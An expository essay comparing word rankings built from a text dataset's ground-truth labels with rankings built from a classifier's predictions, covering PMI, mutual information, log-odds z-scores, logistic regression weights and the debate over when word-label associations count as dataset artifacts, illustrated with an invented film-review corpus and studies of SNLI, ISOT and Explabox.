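# Data-based and model-based rankings of the words that matter to a text classifier

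## What it means to rank words by the labels or by the classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns each document to one class from a fixed set, for example by sorting film reviews into positive and negative. People often summarise such a program with a ranked list of the words that go most strongly with a class, such as "positive". A list computed from the classes recorded in the dataset describes the data, while one computed from what the classifier does with the documents describes the classifier. The two lists can look much alike, so it is easy to mistake a fact about the reviews for a fact about the program.

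A document is any text to be classified, such as a review, an email or an abstract. Software first splits it into tokens, which are mostly words but can also be punctuation marks or pieces of words. Most classifiers learn from examples. In *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the usual arrangement, in which people label a set of documents with their classes by hand (the training set) and a learning algorithm uses these documents to build a rule for classifying new ones. Developers set aside other labelled documents as a test set to check how well the classifier does on texts it did not learn from.

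Once the classifier has run, every labelled document has two labels. The ground-truth label, y, is the class in the dataset, and the predicted label, ŷ, is the class the classifier gives. According to lecture slides from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), most labels in language processing are human annotations, and annotators always disagree to some extent, even on simple tasks. The slides call "gold standard" a better term than "ground truth". Where y and ŷ differ, people usually assume the classifier made an error, but sometimes the ground-truth label is wrong.

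Each document has two labels, one from the data and one from the classifier. Ranking words by the data labels shows which words are associated with a class in the data. Ranking them by the classifier can show which words are associated with its decisions or which words influence them. This distinction matters because a word can be associated with the decisions without influencing them.

Jurafsky and Martin give a worked example, meant to teach something else, that shows how counting words by predicted label can include a word the classifier ignored. They train a naive Bayes classifier on five short film reviews, three negative and two positive. The classifier scores each class by multiplying the share of training documents in that class by one probability for each word of the new document, and it picks the class with the higher score. For the new document "predictable with no fun", it predicts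 negative, with a score nearly twice that of positive. The word "with" did not occur in the training reviews, so the classifier drops it before computing the scores. A count by predicted label still includes "with" under negative, because the word appears in a document predicted to be negative.

The count also puts "fun" under negative, even though the word pushes this document towards positive: its estimated probability is 2/29 in positive reviews and 1/34 in negative ones. This is only one document, and over a large test set "fun" would probably appear mostly in positive predictions. More documents would not solve the problem for "with". If writers of negative reviews happened to favour that word, it could top the list for negative predictions although the classifier deletes it every time.

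"Model-based" covers two kinds of score. A predicted-label score measures how strongly a word is associated with ŷ, using the same counting method that could be applied to y. A reliance score estimates how much a word changes the classifier's output. It can be computed by deleting the word and running the classifier again, or by attribution, which gives each word a number for its contribution to one output. TextExplainer, a tool in the Python library ELI5, uses deletion. It makes many copies of a document with some of the words removed, collects the classifier's probabilities for each copy, and trains a simpler classifier to predict those probabilities ("not the true labels!", as the documentation notes).

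In a manual demonstration, the same ELI5 page removes "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and two other words from a post and recomputes the classifier's probabilities. The classifier then assigns 0.376 to the medical newsgroup and 0.414 to one about Christianity, which ELI5 describes as a large change. A table of words against predicted labels doesn't contain this information, because it is built without altering any documents.

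### One argument in text_explainability and Explabox

The choice between y and ŷ is unusually visible in text_explainability, a Python package by Marcel Robeer. Its documentation, *A generic explainability architecture for explaining text machine learning models* (Robeer, 2021), divides explanations into local and global. A local explanation concerns the prediction for a single document, while a global one concerns a whole dataset or the classifier's behaviour on it. Robeer's "global" therefore includes both data-based and model-based lists.

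Other tools use "global" more narrowly. The function in Google Cloud's *The ML.GLOBAL_EXPLAIN function* produces a global explanation by aggregating local explanations over the evaluation data, not by counting words under labels. A reader of a "global" word list therefore has to find out whether it came from ground-truth labels, predicted labels or attributions.

Two of the package's global methods produce word lists. TokenFrequency gives the most frequent tokens for each label. TokenInformation ranks tokens by their mutual information with the label, which is how much a token reduces uncertainty about a document's label. Both methods use the ground-truth labels when `explain_model=False` and the classifier's predictions for the same documents when `explain_model=True`, with no change to the formula.

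In Robeer's short example of TokenFrequency, the call contains a dataset, its labels, `explain_model=False` and a request for the top three tokens per label, but no classifier. The resulting list is data-based in the strict sense because it could exist before anyone had trained a model.

Most users will probably meet these methods through Explabox, a larger toolkit for auditing text models. Robeer, Bron and colleagues (2025) say in *Explabox* that they developed it for the Netherlands National Police, where models have to satisfy developers, internal auditors, and legal and ethical oversight bodies. The toolkit has four steps (explore, examine, explain and expose), and text_explainability supplies the explain step. Explabox wraps the two methods as `token_frequency` and `token_information`.

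Robeer and colleagues describe the global part of the explain step as summarising "model-labelled data", which is more exact than the argument name `explain_model`. Setting the argument to `True` makes the function replace one column of labels with the classifier's predicted labels and count again. It does not inspect the classifier's weights or try deleting words. The result is therefore a predicted-label score, which does not directly measure reliance. Explabox has separate functions for local attributions and for testing how the output responds to altered text.

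A frequency list favours common words whatever the class. The default filter described in the documentation removes only "a", "an" and "the", so words such as "and" or "film" may well top both the positive and the negative lists. Mutual information does not rank a word highly merely for being common, but `token_information` returns a single list for all classes, so a developer has to go back to the counts to see which class a word goes with.

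### Label source and data split

The function signatures in National Police Lab AI's *explabox*, the toolkit's reference documentation, include the defaults `splits='test'`, `explain_model=True` and `k=25`. Calling `token_frequency()` without arguments therefore returns the 25 most frequent tokens in the test set for each predicted label. This list is model-based, although the function's name doesn't indicate that.

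The first word list in Explabox's *Example Usage* tutorial, by contrast, is based on the training data and its ground-truth labels (`splits='train'`, `explain_model=False`). The data are a small subset of the UCI Drug Reviews, a collection of more than 200,000 reviews by patients, and the demo includes a classifier that sorts the reviews into negative, neutral and positive. The ground-truth labels come from the patients' own ratings on a ten-star scale, cut into three bands (the tutorial gives them as 1–5, 5–6 and 6–10, which overlap at the edges), so a label may not match how the text reads. The tutorial then notes that one could also use the test split, or the model's predictions in place of the ground-truth labels.

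The choice of labels is separate from the choice of data, so there are four possible lists, using ground-truth or predicted labels on training or test data. A developer who runs the tutorial's call and then the default call switches from ground-truth labels on training data to predicted labels on test data. If "nausea" ranks high under negative in one list and is missing from the other, the two lists aren't enough to explain why. The classifier may not treat reviews with "nausea" as the patients did, or fewer patients in the test set may have written about nausea, which would have nothing to do with the classifier.

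A fair comparison changes one setting at a time. To compare the data-based ranking with the model-based one, the developer keeps the split fixed and switches `explain_model`. To find out whether the training and test documents differ in vocabulary, they keep `explain_model=False` and switch the split. The other settings, including the filter words and lower-casing, must also match. With `k=25`, a word at rank 25 drops off the list whether it falls to rank 26 or rank 2,000; setting `k` to `None` returns every word. Explabox records the data subsets and parameters behind each call, so a developer can check how an old list was produced.

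It also matters whether both rankings are computed on the training set or the test set. The classifier learned from the training labels, so its predictions usually match the labels better on training documents than on new ones, which makes the data-based and model-based lists more alike. This similarity can be falsely reassuring, so the test set is better for the comparison if the question is how the classifier will treat new documents.

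### A worked corpus

To illustrate the difference, suppose a test set has 1,000 film reviews, 500 labeled positive and 500 labeled negative. A classifier also predicts positive for 500 and negative for 500. The invented counts for four words are as follows.

| Word | Reviews containing the word | Of these, labelled positive | Of these, predicted positive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| excellent | 100 | 90 | 95 |
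| Spielberg | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| not | 300 | 120 | 90 |
| plot | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| *All reviews* | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The table counts reviews, so a review that contains "not" five times adds one to the row. Software may instead count every occurrence. The Explabox functions pass their extra settings to a word counter, and a common one, scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.CountVectorizer*, counts every occurrence by default. There is some reason to count only presence for sentiment, because Jurafsky and Martin report that whether a word occurs seems to matter more than how often, and that capping each word's count at one per document often improves a classifier.

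Counting also ignores word order. "Not" appears in 120 reviews with a positive label, which is unsurprising, since people write "not bad" and "do not miss it" about films they enjoyed. A classifier may well respond to "not" together with the word after it, but a list of single words puts "not" and "bad" in separate rows, whichever labels the developer uses.

The column of ground-truth labels describes the reviews and does not depend on the classifier. A developer can learn from it that 16 of the 20 reviews mentioning Spielberg have a positive label. That proportion might reflect the films he made, the people who chose to review them, or how the corpus was collected.

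The column of predicted labels shows the classifier's output on these same reviews. The classifier predicted positive for all 20 reviews containing "Spielberg", including the four labeled negative. The developer could not have known that from the dataset alone. Equal totals, however, do not show that the predictions match the labels. The 500 reviews predicted positive need not be the 500 labeled positive, and the two entries of 100 for "plot" could likewise refer to different reviews. The classifier could get every review containing "plot" right, or every one wrong, and produce the same counts.

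The classifier may have labeled those 20 reviews positive because it learned to treat the director's name as a sign of praise. Or it may ignore the name, and its predictions may depend on "masterpiece" and "moving", if those words are in the same reviews. The count in the column is 20 in both cases. To find out which explanation is right, the developer would have to remove the name from the reviews, change nothing else, and see whether the predictions change.

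## Scores computed from ground-truth labels

A data-based ranking needs only a few counts for each word: how many documents contain it, how many of those have a given ground-truth label, and how many documents have that label overall. In the worked corpus of 1,000 film reviews, 100 reviews contain "excellent", 90 of those are labelled "positive", and 500 reviews are labelled "positive" overall. Several formulas combine these counts, and they put quite different words first. A reader who doesn't know which formula produced a list can easily mistake a property of the formula for a property of the reviews.

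The crudest score is a word's count within one class, roughly as in Robeer's TokenFrequency. In the worked corpus, "not" ranks first for both classes because it is a common word, appearing in 120 positive reviews and 180 negative ones.

Scores that compare the two classes can still rank very common words highly. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, tested several scores on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000, with the speaker's party as the label. When they subtracted one party's raw counts from the other's, "the", "of" and "and" came out as Republican words because Republicans had said more. Subtracting proportions removed that bias, but "to" then dominated the Democratic list and "the" dominated the Republican one. A difference in proportions varies most by chance for frequent words, so these words end up at both extremes of the ranking.

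Many people deal with this by deleting function words before counting. Monroe and colleagues think the problem is how frequent the words are, not their grammatical role. Deleting function words would remove "her", which clearly has political content in a debate about abortion, and would keep "Senate", a frequent word that the difference in proportions had marked as Democratic.

### Pointwise mutual information

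PMI compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(w, y) = log₂ ( p(w, y) / (p(w) × p(y)) )

Here p(w, y) is the share of all documents that contain the word w and have the label y. For "excellent" and the positive label, the ratio is 0.09 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 1.8, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.85. "Spielberg" gets 0.68, "plot" gets 0 because it is equally common in both classes, and "not" gets −0.32.

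The formula simplifies to log₂ ( p(y | w) / p(y) ), where p(y | w) is the share of the word's documents that have the label. For a given label, PMI depends only on this share, however many documents contain the word. A word that occurs in just one review, a positive one, has a share of 100% and a PMI of 1, the highest possible value here, so it ranks above "excellent". Any real corpus contains many such words. Suppose 1,000 words with no connection to sentiment each occur in three reviews. By chance, about 125 of them will occur only in positive reviews and tie for first place.

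Common words also have a lower maximum PMI. A word in 900 of the 1,000 reviews can be in at most 500 positive ones, so its PMI with the positive label can't exceed 0.15.

People who use PMI therefore nearly always add some protection against rare words. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) ranks words by PMI in SNLI, a corpus of sentence pairs. For each pair, a crowd worker received a photo caption (the premise) and wrote a second sentence (the hypothesis) that was definitely true given the caption (labelled entailment), possibly true (neutral), or definitely false (contradiction). The paper applies add-100 smoothing before computing PMI, so that small counts carry little weight. Adding 100 to each word's count in each class of the film corpus lowers the PMI of the single-review word from 1 to 0.007 and that of "Spielberg"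 from 0.68 to 0.08, but leaves "excellent" at 0.34.

Even after this heavy smoothing, the top words in SNLI were not very common. The five highest-scoring words for contradiction each appeared in 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradiction hypotheses.

### Mutual information

Mutual information takes the average of PMI over all four combinations of a word being present or absent and a label being positive or negative, and weights each combination by how often it occurs:

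MI(w) = Σ p(w, y) × log₂ ( p(w, y) / (p(w) × p(y)) )

The course page *discriminating words* explains that the result is zero when the word and the label are independent. When the two labels are equally common, the result is at most one bit.

The weighting largely removes PMI's problem with rare words. The word found in a single positive review has a mutual information of only 0.001 bits, compared with 0.058 for "excellent", 0.012 for "not" and 0.006 for "Spielberg". "Not" now ranks above "Spielberg" because a moderate lean across 300 reviews reduces uncertainty more than a strong lean across 20. But mutual information has no sign, so "not" and "excellent" both rank near the top even though they lean in opposite directions.

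### Log-odds with a Dirichlet prior

Monroe and colleagues start from the odds of a word, which are its occurrences in a class divided by the occurrences of all other words in that class. They take the logarithm of the odds in each class and subtract:

δ = log ( (c₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − c₁ − α) ) − log ( (c₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − c₂ − α) )

The word occurs c₁ times among the n₁ words of the first class and c₂ times among the n₂ words of the second. The extra terms come from a Dirichlet prior, a standard way to specify expected word proportions in advance. The prior in effect adds α imaginary occurrences of the word to each class, and α₀ is the total added per class across the vocabulary. Without it, any word that appears in only one class would have an infinite score.

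A small α prevents the infinities but doesn't produce a sensible list. In the Senate speeches, the most extreme words were still oddities such as "bankruptci" and "Chines" (software had cut words to their stems). Like PMI, δ varies most by chance for rare words. A minimum count doesn't really fix this, because words that barely meet the minimum then fill the top of the list.

The solution is to divide δ by its standard deviation, which is approximately the square root of 1/(c₁ + α) + 1/(c₂ + α). This gives a z-score, usually written ζ, which is small when the counts are small. The prominent words in this ranking did match the parties' arguments. Republicans talked about the baby and the details of the procedure, and Democrats talked about women and their right to choose.

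Some function words still ranked too high, so Monroe and colleagues also made the prior informative by setting each word's α in proportion to its frequency in Senate speech on all topics. A common word then gets many imaginary occurrences in both parties' speech, so it ranks high only if the parties' actual use of it differs a lot. "The", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the Republican top 20, and words such as "infant", "brutal" and "brain" entered it.

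The film corpus can illustrate both versions if we assume that each class has 50,000 words in total and that no review uses any of the four words more than once. With α at 0.01, ζ is 6.6 for "excellent", 2.5 for "Spielberg", 0 for "plot" and −3.4 for "not". If the prior instead adds 50,000 imaginary words to each class, in the proportions of the whole corpus, "Spielberg" gains ten occurrences in each class. Its counts rise from 16 and 4 to 26 and 14, and its ζ falls to 1.9, just under the usual cutoff of 1.96 for a single test at the 5% level. The ζ for "excellent" falls only to 5.5.

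The method remains popular for comparing texts, including texts by language models. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) applied it to justifications of personality disorder diagnoses, some written by people and some by models, because it works on small corpora of unequal size. The paper compared how informative the output of several configurations was and chose one that removed function words, which *Fightin' Words* advises against. This is a reasonable way to get a readable list, but it makes the list weaker evidence of which kinds of word differ.

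*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) compared the feedback that language models wrote on the same essays when the prompt described the student differently, for example as falling short of academic standards or exceeding them. It kept words with |z| above 1.96 and at least 30 occurrences. Without a prior, that cutoff would include about one in twenty of the words whose use doesn't differ, which is many words in a large vocabulary. The informative prior reduces that number but doesn't set a known limit on it.

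*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) computes a z-score for each word separately on two benchmarks and ranks words by the smaller of the two scores, so a word that is distinctive on only one benchmark can't reach the top.

### The z-statistic

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a simpler test that looks only at the occurrences of the word itself:

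z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

The word occurs n times, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word and the label were unrelated. The denominator is the standard deviation of the share over n independent draws with probability p₀. For "excellent", the score is (0.9 − 0.5) / √(0.25/100) = 8.0, so the observed share is eight standard deviations above an even split.

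| Word | Positive reviews containing it | PMI with positive | Mutual information (bits) | ζ, weak prior | z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| excellent | 90 | 0.85 | 0.058 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Spielberg | 16 | 0.68 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| plot | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 120 | −0.32 | 0.012 | −3.4 | −3.5 |

Ignoring sign, "Spielberg" has about twice the association of "not" by PMI, but "not" ranks higher by z. The rankings differ because z is a word's lean from 50% multiplied by √n, where n is the number of reviews containing the word (and divided by a constant). "Spielberg" leans three times as far from 50% as "not", but "not" occurs in 15 times as many reviews, and √15 is almost 4.

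In a large corpus, the z-statistic can favour frequent words over more predictive ones. In a corpus of 100,000 reviews, half of them positive, a word that appears in 90,000 reviews, 52% of which are positive, has a z of 12 and a PMI of 0.06. A word that appears in only 100 reviews, all positive, has a z of 10 and a PMI of 1. The z-statistic ranks the first word higher, although the second, when it appears, is a much better guide to a review's sentiment. A high z is strong evidence that an association exists, but the association may be very weak.

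### SNLI under the two scores

Gardner and colleagues computed z for each of the roughly 28,000 words in SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3 because the corpus has three equally common labels. They removed punctuation, split the text at spaces, and counted every repetition of a word as a separate occurrence. They flagged words using a significance level of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the vocabulary at or below about 1%.

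After the correction, a word needs a z of about 5. For a word with 100 occurrences, this means that about 57% of them must be under one label. The required share falls to 41% for a word with 1,000 occurrences and to 36% for a word with 10,000, barely above the 33% expected by chance. On a plot of share against frequency, this boundary is a curve that falls towards one third, while a PMI cutoff is a horizontal line, because with balanced labels PMI depends only on the share.

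Gardner and colleagues found many more words above the curve than a PMI analysis would suggest. The two words with the highest z for neutral were "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment was "there". All three are very common words that lean slightly toward their label.

A cutoff on the share excludes frequent words such as "for" and "to", as a later word list shows. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, looked for "give-away" words in about a third of SNLI's training data. They kept words with at least 80% of their occurrences under one label and sorted them by frequency. The first neutral word on their SNLI list is "tall", with 418 occurrences. "For" and "to" must be far more frequent than that in over 130,000 English sentences, so they must be missing because their shares are under 80%.

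Their counts also show that the two scores can rank words within a class differently. "No" (capitalized) occurs 134 times, 93% of them in contradictions, and "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions. "No" has the higher PMI (1.48 against 1.33), but "sleeping" has the higher z-statistic (about 45 against 15).

Proebsting and Poliak tested whether datasets written by language models contain annotation artifacts (clues to the label left by the way the text was produced) and social biases, as datasets written by crowd workers do. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. In GPT-4's version, "swimming" occurs 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions, and it covers far more of the data than any give-away word in the human version. They also ranked words with a chi-squared test, which Monroe and colleagues describe as nearly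 identical to ranking by z, and trained naive Bayes classifiers on the top few. With ten words, the classifiers passed 60% accuracy on each model-written dataset, but on SNLI they only narrowly beat guessing the most common label.

The number of words the z-statistic flags depends partly on the size of the dataset. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the analysis on a random 24% of SNLI, they found far fewer flagged words, although the workers and the instructions were the same. Counts of flagged words are therefore hard to compare between datasets of different sizes.

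The other is p₀. In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) applied the test to about 5,000 commonsense statements, only about 22% of which are labeled "plausible". They set p₀ to each label's actual share, tested 3,852 words, and ignored words with fewer than 20 occurrences. If they had kept p₀ at one half, an average word that occurred 100 times, 22 of them in plausible statements, would have had a z of −5.6 and looked like strong evidence of implausibility.

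A flagged word has a detectable association with a label, and it is a separate question whether that association is a flaw.

### Linear models fitted to the labels

All of these scores treat one word at a time. Suppose 15 of the 20 reviews that mention "Spielberg" also contain "masterpiece", and all 15 are positive. Of the other five, one is positive. The PMI of "Spielberg" is still 0.68, but nearly all of that comes from appearing alongside "masterpiece". In reviews without "masterpiece", "Spielberg" is associated with negative labels.

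A linear model fitted to the labels can separate the two words. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a document, and turns the sum into a probability for the label. Training fits all the weights together, so a word's weight reflects what it adds given the others. Here "masterpiece" would get a large positive weight, and "Spielberg" might well get a negative one.

With tens of thousands of words and not many more documents, some set of weights will usually fit the training labels almost perfectly by chance. Regularisation prevents this by charging a price for large weights. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) fits a logistic regression by minimising

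½‖β‖² + C Σ ln ( 1 + exp( −yᵢ(β·xᵢ + b) ) )

where β is the list of weights, xᵢ contains the word scores of document i, yᵢ is its label written as +1 or −1, and b is a constant. The sum is small when the model fits the labels, and the first term is small when the weights are. C sets the balance between them. A rare word usually gets a modest weight, since few documents give the model a reason to pay for a large one.

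The penalty also affects words that occur together. If two words always appear in the same documents, the model can put a weight of 2 on one of them or a weight of 1 on each. The predictions are the same, but splitting the weight halves the penalty, so the model splits it. Both words then rank lower than either would alone. An L1 penalty, which is based on the absolute size of the weights, instead sets many weights to exactly zero and may keep only one word of such a pair. So a low weight doesn't show that a word has little to do with the label.

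Verma used these models to audit ISOT, a popular corpus of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles. The real articles all came from Reuters, and the agency's name occurs in 99.2% of them and 0.04% of the fake ones. Despite this strong association, Verma could remove the name, along with the topic field and thousands of duplicate articles, and the model's F1 (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Other words already gave the model nearly all the information that the name did. F1 was still 0.926 when Verma deleted the 1,000 highest-weighted single words. An accurate list of the top 25 words for this corpus would therefore leave out most of what separates the classes.

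SNLI has a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Its highest-PMI words are infrequent, but many weak associations add up. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on all the words and two-word phrases of the hypotheses, without the captions. It got 67% of the labels right, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

The features can also be something other than words. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes a logistic regression that used only surface features of scientific documents, not their content, and matched or beat the winners of the corresponding competitions at detecting machine-written text. On the arXiv documents, the strongest cue was whitespace left over from how the human texts had been collected, which no ranking of words would have shown.

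Fitting a model to the labels makes the ranking less purely data-based. The weights depend on the penalty, C, the vocabulary and the training documents, so changing any of these can give a different list from the same labels. The boundary between data-based and model-based rankings is not sharp, though. Naive Bayes is a classifier, but its weight for a word is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's smoothed frequencies in the two classes, which is almost the same as δ with a weak prior. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of five film reviews, the smoothed frequencies of "fun" are 2/29 in the positive class and 1/34 in the negative class, so its weight towards positive is the natural logarithm of their ratio, 0.85. That number can correctly be presented as a fact about the reviews or as a parameter of the classifier. Logistic regression is more model-based, because none of its weights can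 be computed from one word's counts alone.

Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers for this purpose at all. They argue that senators choose their words partly because of their party, so a model that predicts party from words reverses cause and effect, and it predicts something everybody already knows. This is a good objection if the list is meant to describe how the members of each class write. It also applies to SNLI, where workers knew the label before they wrote the sentence. It is weaker against Verma, who wanted to know how much a classifier could learn from the words, because that requires a model that predicts labels from words.

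Labels can also be partly automatic. In *The Divergence Hypothesis*, Hassan (2026) compared two sets of Twitter posts from the same corpus, both labeled for psychological distress. People judged each post in one set. In the other, a post counted as positive if its author had reported a mental health diagnosis, whatever the post was about. Hassan scored linear models that used either short strings of letters, as a stand-in for vocabulary, or 154 features of style. The style models scored higher than the vocabulary models on the human labels (0.701 against 0.661, in F1 averaged over the classes) and slightly lower on the automatic ones (0.504 against 0.522).

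Hassan takes this as evidence that labels from the two sources reflect different signals in the text. That may be right, but the stress keywords had also been removed from the human-labelled set, which would make vocabulary a weaker signal there no matter who labelled it.

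## When an association between a word and a label is a flaw in the data

In the film corpus, "excellent" and "Spielberg" are both associated with the positive label, but most people would want a classifier to use "excellent" and ignore "Spielberg". The counts don't explain this preference. An artifact is an association that comes from how the data were gathered rather than from the task, so calling a word an artifact requires some view of what the task is. Researchers disagree about this, and the most radical position is that every association between a single word and a label is a flaw.

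### The case against every single-word association

Gardner and colleagues defend this position in the paper that applied the z-statistic to SNLI. They assume that a text's meaning depends on how its words combine, and that each word alone gives little information about the whole. They infer that no single word should carry information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. They therefore consider any association between one word and a label spurious, however sensible it looks, because a program could use it to label texts correctly without interpreting them.

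A task that meets this condition is a "competency problem". Formally, p(y | w) must be the same for every label y, for every word w, so it is 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with SNLI's three. The words can still determine the label jointly. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once under each label, yet anyone who knows English can label all the texts.

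The inference from the first premise is the weak step. Context can reverse the contribution of almost any word, but that doesn't mean it does so half the time. Gardner and colleagues accept that most reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and that a developer who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use this. Their condition makes most sense as a requirement for a test of understanding, not as a description of how people write.

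### A model of biased collection

To show how associations get into data, Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who draws examples from a source in which the word is equally common under both labels. Whenever a negative example contains the word, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws again.

Let f be the share of drawn examples that contain the word. Positive examples with the word make up f/2 of the draws, and the writer keeps them all. Negative examples with the word also make up f/2, but only a fraction 1 − r of them survive. Replacement draws go through the same filter, so they don't change the proportions:

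p(positive | word) = (f/2) / ( f/2 + (1 − r) × f/2 ) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 the share is 0.50, with r = 0.75 it is 0.80, and with r = 1 it is 1.

The observed share in a dataset also varies by chance. If the word occurs n times and p is the share above, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, or (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² × n). The formula in the paper squares the whole fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² before dividing by n. This appears to be a mistake, because at r = 0, where p = 1/2, it gives 1/(16n) instead of 1/(4n). With r = 0.75 and n = 100, the correct standard deviation is 0.04, but the printed formula gives 0.016. The z-statistic is unaffected because its denominator uses the correct variance, p₀(1 − p₀)/n.

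The extra square also doesn't affect the main result, that more data does not remove the bias. With r = 0.75, the observed share is 0.80 ± 0.04 after 100 occurrences and 0.80 ± 0.004 after 10,000. A larger dataset also makes weaker biases detectable, as comparing all of SNLI with a 24% sample showed. Hiring more writers helps if their biases differ and cancel out, but not if they all follow the same instructions.

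Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people write this way, only that the outcome is similar. Even so, the model can be misleading when nobody rejected anything. In the film corpus, 90% of the reviews containing "excellent" are positive, which corresponds to an r of 0.89. The r would be the same if the corpus contained every review ever written. A positive r therefore shows that the split is uneven, but not that the collection process caused it.

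### "Nobody", "amazing" and "7/10"

The argument works best for "nobody" in SNLI. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) counted 2,368 training examples containing the word that were labeled contradiction and only 13 that were not. If writers avoided the word at the same rate r under each of the other two labels, the share of contradictions is 1/(3 − 2r), which puts r at about 0.997. Here people did write sentences to fit a given label, and denying that anyone is in the picture is presumably an easy way to contradict a caption. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words go with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. Serrano and colleagues adopt the premise only for this task and for detecting duplicate questions, where they consider it relatively uncontroversial.

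The association between "amazing" and positive film reviews comes from the word's meaning and would appear in any fair sample of reviews. The association is a flaw only if the dataset is supposed to test whether a classifier can handle "amazing" in negated or sarcastic sentences.

It is harder to decide whether numeric ratings are a flaw in the data. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a glowing film review that ends with "7/10". Changing this to "4/10" was enough to turn a classifier's prediction negative, and the paper treats such ratings as a dataset artifact. But the reviewer wrote the rating to state a verdict, so its association with the label is hardly an accident of how the data was collected. The meaning of "4/10" also depends little on the words around it, so the first premise barely applies. The reason to remove ratings is that a classifier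 can use them to predict the label without using the rest of the text. In the drug reviews from the Explabox tutorial, where the labels come from patients' star ratings, a rating typed into the text would be almost a copy of the label. That is a serious flaw mainly if the classifier will later be used on texts without ratings.

### Informative words and words that change the label

In reply, Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes whether a word is informative about the label from whether changing the word would change the label. He shows the difference with an artificial language in which every sentence has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective phrase, such as "the pizza / turned out to be / crispy and delicious". By construction, the sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective phrase.

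Suppose the writers like pizza and dislike sushi. A parameter α sets the strength of this preference, and a sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.6, 80% of the pizza sentences are positive, and "pizza" would rank high in a data-based ranking. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. Eisenstein regards such associations as the ones to remove. They are also fragile, since reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

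"Delicious" is informative for another reason, which is that most sentences aren't negated. If writers negate one sentence in ten, whatever its sentiment, then 90% of the sentences with a praising adjective are positive. The adjectives and the verbs would both be uninformative only if writers negated exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones, so that "wasn't disappointing" was as common as "was delicious". Nobody writes like that, and a dataset that reflects how people do write isn't biased in any ordinary sense.

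If writers reached this balance, every adjective and verb would have a PMI of zero, but changing "was" to "wasn't" would still reverse the sentiment of any sentence. So a word near the middle of a data-based ranking can still be essential to the label.

Eisenstein concludes that nobody can identify spurious associations without knowledge of the subject. A developer may know, for example, that actors' names shouldn't affect the sentiment of a film review, even if good actors tend to be in good films. His test treats the text as the cause of the label, so it is less clear for SNLI, whose writers received the label first. He leaves such cases to later work.

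Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn the distinction into two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label of a text would change if one replaced the word with another that fits.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question.

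"Spielberg" has low necessity and low sufficiency for positive sentiment, while "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency for contradiction. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, but a reader who can't see the "not" can't label it, so even a perfect classifier has to use the word. Joshi and colleagues object to reliance on "not" only when a classifier ignores the rest of the text, for example by predicting negative sentiment whenever the word appears.

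This directly contradicts Gardner and colleagues on what a good classifier does, but the two papers are closer on what to call spurious. Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and they admit that context may make every word spurious to some degree. They also point out that one association can have two causes. "Not" goes with contradiction in SNLI-style data partly because negation changes meaning and partly because workers tended to negate the caption. A PMI or z-score combines both causes, so part of a word's score can be an artifact while the rest is legitimate.

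Some recent work still uses "artifact" in the broader sense. *UNMASK* (2026) defines an artifact as any attribute that shifts the probability of a label, and then investigates separately which of these attributes a classifier relies on. This definition is convenient for listing attributes to investigate, but an attribute on the list is not necessarily a flaw in the data.

### The limits of balancing

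Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing a dataset until no single word is associated with a label would remove either too little or too much. This is the obvious remedy if every such association is a flaw. In their example, single words are balanced across four training texts, but a classifier could still learn the labels by memorising pairs of words. It would then probably label "not very good" as positive, because the text contains "very good". Context can overturn pairs as well as single words, so the same objection applies to pairs. But balancing the pairs too would mean adding a negative "very good", a positive "very bad" and so on, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document removes all information about the labels.

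Gardner and colleagues concede that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) lists their test's restriction to individual features as a limitation, and instead uses logistic regression on single words and pairs to look for spurious associations.

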